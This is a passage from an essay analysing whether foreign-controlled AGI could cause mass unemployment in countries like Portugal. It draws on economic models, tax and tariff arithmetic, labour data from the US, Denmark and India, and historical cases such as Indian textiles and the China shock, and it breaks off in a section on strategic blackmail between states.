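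Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that firms that are slow to use AI lose customers to automated firms at home or more efficient ones abroad, and then have to dismiss many people at once. Leicht was worried about rigid labour laws rather than a foreign ban. But a firm that could not get AGI would be in the same position, and changing its country's labour laws would not help.

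The two routes partly exclude each other. If the United States keeps AGI from Portuguese firms, those firms cannot replace their staff with it. If it sells AGI to everyone on equal terms, Portuguese firms have the same tools as their competitors. The United States could combine these policies, for example by selling AI for call centres while withholding it from drug companies, but the same job cannot be lost through both routes.

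The routes also threaten different workers. The competition route threatens only jobs whose products can cross a border, so it could close a software company but not a children's nursery. A country can protect its home market by keeping foreign products out, but its exporters would still lose their customers abroad. The import route threatens any job that AI can do, including jobs that serve only local customers.

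Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how the competition route could impoverish a country. They consider a poor country that has only labour to sell and exports simple goods, such as textiles, to pay for food. World output is Y = K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. The wage is then (1 − α)(K/L)^α. Labour-saving technology increases α. If the world has three units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.6, world output grows by 25 percent, but the wage falls by 17 percent, and the poor country's income falls with it. With more than about 7.6 units of capital per worker, the wage would rise instead, because labour would be scarce enough to gain from the extra output.

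Korinek and Stiglitz add that investment may raise wages again in the long run, unless land or natural resources run short. They also point out that a government can tax the winners within its own borders to compensate the losers, but no institution can do this between countries.

### What the argument assumes

For mass unemployment to follow, and for foreign control to make it worse, five things have to be true:

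1. AI can do most of the country's paid tasks for less than the local wage.
2. Its owners can sell it, or what it produces, across the border.
3. New kinds of work do not absorb the people who lose their jobs.
4. The income from AI goes to foreign owners.
5. The home government cannot tax that income.

The first three premises are enough to imply mass unemployment. The last two explain why the country could not support its unemployed. The first premise is easiest to meet in rich countries, since AI that costs $4 an hour undercuts an accountant who earns $20 an hour but not one who earns $2.

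The third premise is the most controversial. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a scenario in which most workers could add no significant economic value beyond what AI can do, even after retraining. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason this might happen. Technology has always created new jobs, but they argue that these jobs recombine basic mental tasks that people could already do. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. An AI that could do all the basic tasks could do the new jobs as soon as they appeared.

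### The wage ceiling

If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $4, no firm has a reason to pay a bookkeeper much more than $4 an hour. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes this precise for an economy with AGI and plenty of computing power. In the long run a worker's wage W obeys

W ≤ A × C

where A is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce, and C is the amount of computing power needed to replace the worker at the most computationally demanding task they do. If AI already does some of that task, the wage equals A × C. If people still do all of it, the wage is lower, because otherwise firms would have automated the work. So a job that only humans do is not necessarily a well-paid one.

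Wages can fall sharply before AI can do everything. Korinek and Suh find that automation first raises wages, because productivity rises while labour is still scarce. Past a certain point, so many people have moved into the tasks machines can't yet do that labour is no longer scarce. Wages then fall to the cost of having a machine do the same amount of work.

Under this formula, the ceiling could still be above today's wages if computing power were expensive or the work required a lot of it. In a country that rents AI from abroad, the ceiling also depends on the price its firms pay, which may be far above what the AI costs to run.

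### A ledger for $100 billion of wages

Suppose a country's firms pay $100 billion a year in wages for work that AGI can do at a fifth of the cost, and they dismiss everyone who did it. The table compares a competitive price, equal to the cost of running the AI, with a monopoly price of nine tenths of the old wages. In the last column, the country owns the AI and spends the running costs at home.

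| Billions of dollars a year | Foreign AI, competitive price | Foreign AI, monopoly price | Home-owned AI, monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages lost | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Paid for AI | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Leaves the country | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Saved by local firms and customers | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Income tax lost, at 30 percent | 30 | 30 | 30 |

As with the bookkeepers in Lisbon, the jobs are lost whoever owns the AI, but the AI's ownership and price affect how much the government can still tax. If the government could tax all savings and profits at 30 percent, it would recover $24 billion of the lost $30 billion when foreign AI is cheap, but only $3 billion when a foreign monopolist sells it. With a domestic monopolist, it would again recover $24 billion, because it could tax the monopolist's $70 billion profit as well as the $10 billion saved by other firms and their customers.

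In practice it would recover less. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) notes that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in the rich countries of the OECD, while governments tax profits and capital gains much more lightly.

The table leaves out what the dismissed workers do next. If they do nothing, the country gets the same work done as before but sends $20 billion or $90 billion abroad, so it is poorer by that amount. If they find other work worth more than the payment, the country is richer. For that, they would need to produce more than a fifth of what they used to if AI is cheap, or more than nine tenths under monopoly pricing.

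### Would the price be a monopoly price?

Control of AGI by a single state makes a monopoly price possible but does not guarantee it, because companies in that state could compete with each other. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI competed for Portuguese customers, the price could stay close to $20 billion. That competition might not last. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) finds economies of scale that could concentrate the market for AI models in fewer companies. The American government could also tax AI exports, which would raise the price abroad even if the companies competed. If China had AGI too, such a tax would drive customers to Chinese suppliers.

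Even a single company might charge less than nine tenths. According to the standard rule that Lehr and Restrepo (2025) start from, a company that maximises profit sets its price P so that

(P − MC) / P = 1/ε

where MC is the cost of supplying one more unit and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. With a cost of 20, a price of 90 is best if ε is about 1.3. If ε is 3, the best price is only 30, because cheap AI would find many more uses. Lehr and Restrepo modify the rule for companies that also care about the workers they displace, but an American company might care less about workers in Portugal than about those in Ohio.

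Firms will pay almost as much for AI as for staff when the two are interchangeable. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. They find that the monopolist typically raises its price until local firms hardly care whether they use AI. The most it can charge falls as AI spreads, because unemployed workers accept lower wages. If wages fell by 40 percent, the work in the ledger would cost $60 billion to do by hand, and AI priced at nine tenths of that would cost $54 billion.

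Athey and Scott Morton describe a possible "double harm". Workers first lose income when AI replaces them. The supplier then raises its price, which makes the goods and services produced with AI more expensive. Firms still do not rehire the workers, because AI remains slightly cheaper. In their model, this happens only if households spend enough on such goods. Regulators would find it hard to prevent, because the supplier can charge both for access and for each use, and would raise one fee if a government capped the other.

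The price might rise further once the country has lost its skills. In Levy Yeyati's model, the supplier and the buyer divide the saving from AI between them, so that

price = s × (cost of human work) + (1 − s) × (supplier's own cost)

where s is the supplier's share of the saving. The monopoly price in the ledger corresponds to a share of seven eighths. Suppose that after some years without practice the country's bookkeepers are 20 percent less productive, so that going back to them would cost $125 billion instead of $100 billion. The supplier could then charge about $112 billion for work that people used to do for $100 billion. No single firm can prevent this by keeping its own bookkeepers, because the loss comes from what all firms do together. A rival supplier could prevent it, provided that switching was cheap enough.

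### Why exporters can afford AI more easily

A country has to pay for imported AI with foreign currency, which it earns mainly by exporting. Levy Yeyati finds that this makes AI much more dangerous in some industries than in others. An exporter that cuts its costs with AI can sell more abroad and earn foreign currency to help pay for the AI, while an accounting firm with local customers can't.

Using Brazil's 2014 accounts, he calculates what share of the saving the supplier must take before further automation reduces the country's real value added, however cheap the AI is to run. Once wages have reached the floor, that threshold is about 0.15 in local services and about 0.66 in industries that trade internationally. For Mexico, his formulas give about 0.17 and 0.45.

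The price of AI can never be less than s times the cost of human work, so a share of 0.15 means that AI costs at least 15 percent as much as people. Even the ledger's competitive price of 20 percent would therefore be slightly too high in Brazilian local services. The seven-eighths share would be far too high for both kinds of industry.

These are thresholds, and Levy Yeyati does not observe how much suppliers actually take. The thresholds also depend on the wage floor. If everyone who lost a job found another, AI that saved money would raise real value added in his comparison, no matter who owned it. Even where automation reduces a country's income, people may be able to buy more if AI keeps getting cheaper.

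### Comparative advantage and scarce computing power

Many economists would object that people can always find something to do, even if AI is better at everything. They would be relying on the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two sides gain from trade when each does the work at which it is relatively best. David Ricardo used it to explain why a country gains from trade with a more productive one.

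Suppose an AI can write ten reports or plan two school lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or plan one lesson. The person should plan lessons, since the AI's lead is smaller there. But the AI can plan a lesson in half an hour, so nobody will pay the person more for a lesson than half an hour of AI costs. If AI costs $1 an hour, the person earns at most 50 cents an hour. If computing power is so scarce that AI costs $40 an hour, the person can earn up to $20.

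Comparative advantage gives people something useful to do, but it does not guarantee a wage they can live on. Restrepo explains that if the supply of computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, an economy that needs more of everything must eventually use computers for the tasks left to people too, such as giving lessons. The cost of the computing then sets the price of that work. Korinek and Stiglitz describe the extreme case, in which what a worker produces is worth less than it costs to keep the worker alive. In a country with unemployment benefits, people would stop working long before wages fell that low.

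The scarcity of computing power is therefore a better reason for optimism than comparative advantage alone. Restrepo cites estimates that the economy's computers could perform 10²¹ operations per second in 2023, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If an AI worker needed as much computing power as a brain, all those computers could have replaced only 1,000 to 100,000 people. The world has many more chips now, but firms in most countries might still have to wait for computing power while the leading state used its computers for research or weapons.

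This protection may not last, because computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, according to an estimate Restrepo cites. The brain is also a poor guide to how much computing power office work requires. Korinek and Suh note that a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

How fast people lose their jobs also depends on whether computing power or the methods for automating work are scarce. If the methods exist but computing power is short, Restrepo finds that automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and each new method spreads at once, some workers suddenly lose much of their income, while others temporarily earn more because only they can do the work AI still cannot. A country that gets AGI late, when it is already cheap to run, would be more likely to go through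 the sudden change.

### Could workers carry on without AGI?

Restrepo also argues that total wages with AGI must be at least as high as before, even if some people earn less. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce what they produced before and earn the same wages. In a competitive economy, they would move there only if they could earn more than in the world with AGI. He admits that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land, energy or other scarce resources, though he expects AGI to increase their supply.

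A whole country could try to be such a zone, but the argument applies less well to countries because they specialise, while Restrepo's group contains every skill in the same proportion as the economy it came from. A country whose people answer phone calls for foreign companies cannot return to its earlier standard of living by banning AGI, because it paid for its imports with that work and its customers now have something cheaper. The argument applies to the world's workers as a group, so the workers of one country could still lose. It works better for a large and varied economy, such as the European Union, than for a small country with one main export.

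### Bottlenecks, physical work and reserved jobs

Some tasks will be harder to automate than others, and people who can do them may become more valuable, as bricklayers might in an economy with unlimited AI architects. Restrepo calls such work bottleneck work if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy and food. He argues that firms will eventually automate all bottleneck work because it is so valuable.

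Other work, which he calls supplementary, may stay with people because the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include hospitality, design and customer support. This would keep people employed, but their wages would be below the ceiling and would not grow with the economy.

Physical work will probably take longer to automate than office work, because it requires robots as well as intelligence. Portugal would still need cooks, nurses and plumbers. But dismissed office workers would look for these jobs too, and wages would fall. These jobs also depend largely on local customers. In Levy Yeyati's model, once wages have reached the floor and national income falls, even jobs that AI cannot do disappear, because people can no longer afford the services.

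Korinek and Suh simulate several scenarios for wages. In two of them, AI can do every task, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Wages collapse as that point approaches, although output grows roughly ten times as fast as usual. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many jobs but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover because investment in machines eventually makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh treat the economy as a single whole, but in a country that imports its AI, the recovery would depend on investors building those machines there.

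A society can also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh, who give priests and judges as examples, find that wages could keep growing despite full automation if there were enough such jobs. This is one of the few remedies a country could adopt without the leading state's help. But the pay for these jobs would have to come from income that had stayed in the country.

### Where the surplus would arise

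Even if people lost their jobs, most of the gain from AGI might stay in the countries that used it, because most of the factories and workers that AI needs are outside the United States. Forethought adds that AI also depends on expert knowledge, trusted brands and relationships with suppliers, and that companies that sell a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of the value it creates.

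Forethought expects most countries to be in the first column of the ledger rather than the second. Its argument is a good objection to the fourth premise, that the income goes abroad, but a much weaker objection to the first three. The owner of a factory near Porto could grow rich from American AI while dismissing everyone in the factory's offices, though the owner would at least pay Portuguese taxes. The argument is also weaker for a country with few factories or brands, and local expertise may not stay valuable for long if people stop practising it.

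A country's share of the gains also depends on how well it uses AI. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States and China will not necessarily gain most from AI just because they develop it. In a Microsoft survey of how many people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders and the United States came 24th. The ranking shows that AI can spread faster in other countries than in the one that develops it, although widespread chatbot use does not mean that a country has reorganised its economy around AI.

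Labour laws matter too, though experts disagree about how. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks Europe's stronger job protection may delay productivity gains but spare it some disruption. Leicht, using illustrative figures, told Reed that protection might hold unemployment at 5 percent for another year or two, until firms failed and it jumped to 15 percent. They disagree partly because they are considering different workers. A law against dismissals can protect town hall staff for as long as taxpayers can afford it, but not the staff of an exporter that has lost its foreign customers.

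### Taxes and tariffs on foreign AI

The last premise, that the home government cannot tax the income from AI, is true of some existing kinds of tax but not others. Wossnig models Britain as a country that pays a foreign owner for AI. The British firm deducts the licence fee as a cost, so corporate tax misses it. A robot tax also misses the fee, because it applies to machines in Britain and the AI model belongs to a company abroad. Taxes on computing or on the amount of text an AI processes largely miss it too. A digital services tax on the foreign company's revenue from British customers does reach the fee, as does a withholding tax, which takes part of it as it leaves the country.

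Leicht, by contrast, recommends paying for the transition through corporate income tax. Which of them is right depends on the price of AI. If foreign AI is cheap, most of the gain goes to local firms' customers or to the firms themselves as profit, which corporate tax can reach. If a monopolist sells it, the fee takes most of the gain, leaving less local profit to tax.

If the fee remains untaxed, the loss can accumulate. In Wossnig's model, the fee is about an eighth of British output every year, and the foreign owners who receive it gradually use it to buy British companies and equipment, until they own about 70 percent of the country's capital. If the fee grew to a quarter or almost half of output, they would eventually own nearly all of it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that such payments may reduce inequality within a country, since fewer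 of the people who profit from AI live there. But the country as a whole would have less to spend.

A tax on AI services could raise about $30 billion, as much as the lost income tax. Levy Yeyati's formula implies that a monopolist would bear most of it, because it already charges local firms nearly as much as they would pay people. With the ledger's monopoly price, a tax of 50 percent would raise that amount, while the total cost to local firms would rise only from $90 billion to about $91 billion. With a competitive price of $20 billion, it would take a tax of 150 percent, and AI would then cost local firms $50 billion, still half of what they used to pay in wages.

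Saving the jobs themselves with a tariff is much harder. At the competitive price, the tariff would have to exceed 400 percent before people were cheaper than AI. Local firms would then have far higher costs than foreign competitors, so jobs protected from imported AI could still be lost to foreign competition. The country could refund the tariff to exporters, but then exporters would replace their staff with AI. A high tariff is therefore best suited to services that foreigners cannot easily provide from a distance.

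Taxing AI to support the unemployed looks more promising, and technically any country could do it, but the supplier's government may object. The United States could answer a 50 percent tax with tariffs on Portuguese goods, or stop selling the AI that Portuguese firms had come to depend on.

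## What the evidence on jobs shows so far

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment anywhere. The best evidence of a smaller effect comes from the United States, where firms have hired fewer young people for the kinds of work that AI can do. Economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to AI.

### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that were ADP clients continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much a language model could speed up the work.

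OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

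Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young people left those jobs also fell. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it. Base pay hardly changed. In economic models of AGI, wages fall towards the cost of the AI, but so far employers have reduced the number of jobs instead.

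The 19 percent figure comes from comparing occupations that differ in more than their exposure to AI. The more exposed occupations also employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. The smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect if graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at much of what universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

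Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in the pandemic, and some of their later decline was a return to normal. But they had lost that advantage by November 2022, and the gap with less exposed occupations kept widening for more than three years afterwards.

ADP's clients are also not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error on the survey figure includes zero. The results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

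Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the pattern is new. They compare young workers' employment in exposed and other industries, then subtract the same difference for older workers. On this measure, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 percent by the end of 2025. It fell by about 15 percent during and after the 2001 recession, and by about 18 percent during and after the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, which does not seem to have happened this time. AI may therefore be part of the cause of the recent fall, but a similar fall can happen without it.

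Remote work is another possible cause, since firms may find it harder to train juniors who work from home. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Lambert and Schindler find that remote work can explain the fall in junior hiring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the decline even in jobs exposed to AI that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The Stanford lab also describes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not.

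### Denmark and Norway

Denmark gets most of its AI from American companies, so it is a better test of what happens in a country that doesn't lead in AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

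A study of Danish workers found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Low use doesn't explain the result, since 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot on the job where employers encouraged it and provided both a chatbot and training. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young people's jobs more than other workplaces did. This is hard to reconcile with the American finding about firms that adopted AI, and it suggests that the decline had another cause, at least in Denmark.

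The Danish study is good evidence against the import route, in which a firm rents foreign AI and dismisses its staff. It is weaker evidence against the competition route, because if foreign rivals with better AI took customers from all Danish firms equally, users and non-users of AI would suffer equally, and comparing them would not reveal the harm. The records also end in December 2024, so they cover only systems much weaker than today's.

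Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that a Norwegian study with data back to 2015 also found no statistically significant effect on young workers. Roberto Iacono, who co-wrote the study, said it was "simply too early to tell" and saw a tendency in the data that could make it harder for young people to enter exposed occupations. In the United States, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that researchers from Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found broad stability in the mix of occupations over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

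The decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe could easily fail to show up in national totals, because people aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford lab's payroll sample. The null results and the payroll study therefore conflict less than they seem to. They differ on what caused a change among a small group, and none of them found large losses in the workforce as a whole.

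### What the unemployment rate can show

American unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). That is a fifth of the level that would count as mass unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 86,000. Revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

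The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November. If all those people had stayed in the labour force and looked for jobs, the rate would still have been only about 4.1 percent. Slow job growth is also less alarming than it used to be. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is near zero.

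These figures show that the country with the most AI still has plenty of work for people. They do not reveal AI's effect on jobs, because jobs elsewhere could offset those lost to AI, and interest rates and immigration also affect the totals. They are also weak evidence about the harm from foreign AI, since Americans mostly use AI made by American companies.

### India and the Philippines

India's IT services companies write and maintain software for foreign clients and have traditionally charged by the hour. If AI in rich countries can take jobs from poorer ones, these companies should be among the first to lose business.

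Indian IT companies' prices are falling. Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026), a report with interviews by Reuters, quotes the head of Persistent Systems as saying that clients want the same work for 25 to 30 percent less. Other clients use AI to do the work themselves. In one contract, the German utility E.ON reportedly pays HCLTech nothing for the first year, and later payments depend on results. Revenue at four of the largest companies grew by only 1 to 3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and by August the main index of Indian IT shares had fallen by a fifth since the start of the year.

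Employment has held up better. India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 people between April and September, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025 (Das, 2026, *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*). The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services, the largest of them, had laid off nearly 20,000 people. The five employ more than a million people, so their workforce grew by at most about 1.6 percent. Recent graduates made up 60 to 65 percent of the net new hires, the opposite of the American pattern. But one analyst said the companies were heading for their weakest hiring in a decade, and data from the staffing firm Xpheno show a 3 percent fall in IT and engineering staff in 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026).

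Employment can rise despite such large price cuts if clients order enough extra work. A company that cut all its prices by 25 percent and still grew its revenue by 2 percent would be selling about 36 percent more work (1.02 / 0.75 = 1.36). Not every client gets such a discount, but AI does seem to be increasing the amount of work clients order as well as reducing the price. Smaller companies have gained most from this. Persistent's revenue rose by 16 percent in the second quarter, and that of Coforge, another mid-sized company, rose by a third.

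India's companies are having difficulties even though they can use the same AI as their clients. A company that sells labour can lose business because its customers need less of it. If the United States also withheld its best AI systems, Indian companies would face the same lower prices without those systems to make their own staff more productive.

The Philippines may be more vulnerable, because call-centre work is easier to automate than maintaining a bank's software. Its outsourcing association, IBPAP, counted about 1.8 million jobs and $38 billion of revenue across call centres and back-office work in 2024, both up from the year before. Those figures date from before companies had AI agents that could handle long and complicated requests, so they don't show whether the industry is losing jobs now.

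### Exposure in rich and poor countries

Researchers can estimate how many jobs AI might affect in countries without good payroll data. They score the tasks in each occupation, then count the people who work in it. The estimates differ widely because researchers count different things.

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), counts all jobs in which generative AI could do or assist with a significant part of the work. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* separates jobs at risk of automation from jobs that AI could make much more productive, according to Himal Press (*AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones*, 2026). A 2024 staff study by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used a broader measure that covered AI in general.

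| Share of jobs, in percent | Poorer countries | Rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI (IMF staff, 2024) | 26 | 60 |
| Exposed to generative AI (Gmyrek and colleagues) | 15 | 32 |
| At risk of automation (World Bank) | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Much more productive with AI (World Bank) | 16.2 | 18.7 |

"Poorer" means low-income countries in the first two rows and all developing countries in the last two. On every measure, Portugal could lose a larger share of its jobs than Malawi. The largest figure for jobs at risk is only 14.2 percent of the workforce, but an AI that could do nearly all office work would put many more jobs at risk than today's systems do.

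Poor countries may still fare worse than rich ones. Gmyrek and colleagues find that even in poor countries, the people whose jobs AI could automate usually have an internet connection already, so their employers could replace them fairly quickly. Many of the people AI could help have no connection. Clerical jobs are also some of the best jobs in a poor country, and they helped women enter paid work in today's rich countries. A poor country could lose these jobs before it had many of them.

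But the same researchers think the usual scores exaggerate the effect in poor countries. The scores treat an accountant's work as the same everywhere, whereas surveys show that workers in poorer countries do much less of the analytical work that AI is good at. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, try to avoid this problem by using a language model to classify 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies. Their results therefore depend on how accurately the model classifies work in places on which it may have little information.

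Actual use of AI is also very uneven. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF paper (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), finds that use in developing countries is mostly confined to a small group of professionals, and that not having English as an official language is an obstacle. For now, this limited use protects some workers but keeps others from the gains.

### Indian spinners and British machines

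Countries have lost jobs before because another country led in technology. In the early eighteenth century, India was the world's main exporter of cotton cloth. Broadberry and Gupta (2009) calculate in *Lancashire, India, and Shifting Competitive Advantage in Cotton Textiles* that British wages were then more than four times as high as Indian ones. This gave British manufacturers good reason to replace workers with machines, and after the Napoleonic Wars the machines were productive enough for them to undercut Indian producers despite paying higher wages.

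By the middle of the nineteenth century, India had lost its export market for textiles and much of its home market, mostly to Britain, according to Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008) in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India*. British cloth's share of the Indian market rose from about 5 percent in the early 1830s to about 60 percent around 1880.

The number of jobs lost is uncertain because India had no census until the 1870s. The historian Amiya Bagchi estimated that in the region of Gangetic Bihar, the share of people who lived from industry fell from 18.6 percent around 1810 to 8.5 percent in 1901. Another historian, Marika Vicziany, has argued that the early figure is unreliable. Many of the people it counts were women who spun thread at home part of the day, so their families lost income without anyone becoming unemployed in the modern sense. Clingingsmith and Williamson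 also blame some of the early decline on drought and the collapse of the Mughal empire, which raised food prices and therefore the wages Indian cloth-makers had to pay.

India's textile industry took about a century to recover. Merchants in Bombay opened mills with British machinery from the 1850s, but by 1914 the mills employed only about a quarter of a million people. India won back most of its home market in the 1930s, after the colonial government gained more freedom to tax British cloth.

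India's loss of its textile industry is a poor guide to what AGI would do to an independent country such as Portugal, because India was a British colony. Britain taxed Indian cloth heavily for decades and kept India's own tariffs low, whereas Portugal could tax foreign AI and spend the money on its unemployed. India also lost one large industry, and its displaced spinners and weavers could look for work on farms, while AGI could affect most kinds of office work at once.

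Textile machinery spread more easily than rented AGI might. Britain restricted its export until 1843, but manufacturers abroad obtained or copied it, and a mill owner in Bombay who had bought a spinning machine could keep using it whatever Britain did. A firm that rents AGI can't keep using it if the supplier cuts off access, though it could switch to an open-weight model if one is good enough for its work.

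### The China shock

The "China shock", the sudden growth of Chinese exports in the 1990s and 2000s, offers much better data, and the country that lost jobs was rich and independent. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labour markets in the United States, some of which had specialised in goods that China began to export, such as furniture. To separate Chinese competition from changes in American demand, it used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. It attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

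A later study, *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016), put the loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. That is less than 2 percent of American employment, but the losses were severe because they were concentrated in particular towns.

Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) get a smaller number. In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, they model how workers move between industries and states, and find that the shock eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs but made Americans slightly better off on average. Comparing towns measures only how much worse some did than others, so it cannot by itself show how much they all gained from cheaper goods.

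Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the damage persisted. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers until 2019. Total employment in the affected places recovered within about a decade, mainly because younger people and immigrants took jobs in services such as health care and retail. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs or to other towns, and many of the people who had lost their jobs never recovered.

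The shock also shows that a government able to compensate people may not do so. The US government could tax the American companies and customers who gained from Chinese imports, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that benefits and other public payments replaced only about a tenth of the income that households in affected areas lost. A country whose AI income went abroad would have less to tax, but keeping the income at home would not be enough to protect its workers.

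AGI could be worse than the China shock because services absorbed the next generation of workers after that shock, and AGI could do much of that service work too. It could also spread faster. China had to build factories and ports before it could export, but an AI company with enough chips can serve a new country at once. On the other hand, an accountant in Lisbon can use foreign AI to do more work, at least while the work still requires an accountant, whereas a furniture worker in North Carolina gained only cheaper goods from Chinese imports.

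### Does it matter who owns the AI?

The payroll study gives a rough upper limit for the displacement visible so far. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the Stanford lab's sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of this age group in the payroll study worked in the more exposed occupations. If their employment in those occupations had grown by 10 percent instead of falling by 11, total employment would be about 0.9 percent higher (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.009). This assumes that AI caused the whole gap and that none of these young people found other work, so the true loss in the sample is probably smaller. The loss is also below the high estimate for the China shock, though it has built up in less than four years and is still growing.

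None of these studies compares AI from a domestic company with AI from a foreign one, so the closest thing to a test is a comparison between countries. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen both in the United States, which makes the leading models, and in Denmark, which mostly buys them. If foreign ownership caused these losses, Denmark should have done worse. The data show no sign of that, but the Danish records end too early to rule it out.

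India is visibly losing income, but the loss depends more on who buys the work than on who owns the AI. A bank in Ohio that uses AI to maintain its own software no longer needs an Indian contractor, and the contractor would lose the same business if the AI were Chinese. If the AI were Indian, India would earn a licence fee, but the fee could be worth much less than the contract if several AI companies competed on price.

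## What strategic blackmail is, and how often it has worked

Strategic blackmail is a threat by one state to harm another unless the second state gives something up. The United States would be blackmailing Portugal if it threatened to disable Portuguese banks unless Portugal abolished a tax on American AI. An American company that puts Portuguese bookkeepers out of work isn't blackmailing Portugal, because it only wants customers.

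The American economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of the theory during the Cold War, called such threats "compellence". They are not always unjust. By June 1945, French troops had occupied a valley in northern Italy against the Allies' plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. According to Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The threat worked because the army depended completely on those supplies.

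### Deterrence, conquest, bargaining and dependence

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from acting. A state that wants to deter an attack can announce how it will respond and then wait. A blackmailer, who demands action, has to set a deadline, because otherwise the target can put off complying. If the deadline is too short, the target can't comply even if it wants to. Demands for action are also harder to understand than demands for inaction. In Schelling's example, "Stop where you are" is simple, but "Go back" doesn't specify how far.

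A country that obeys a deterrent threat can see year after year that nothing happens to it, while one that gives in to blackmail has only the blackmailer's promise not to make another demand.

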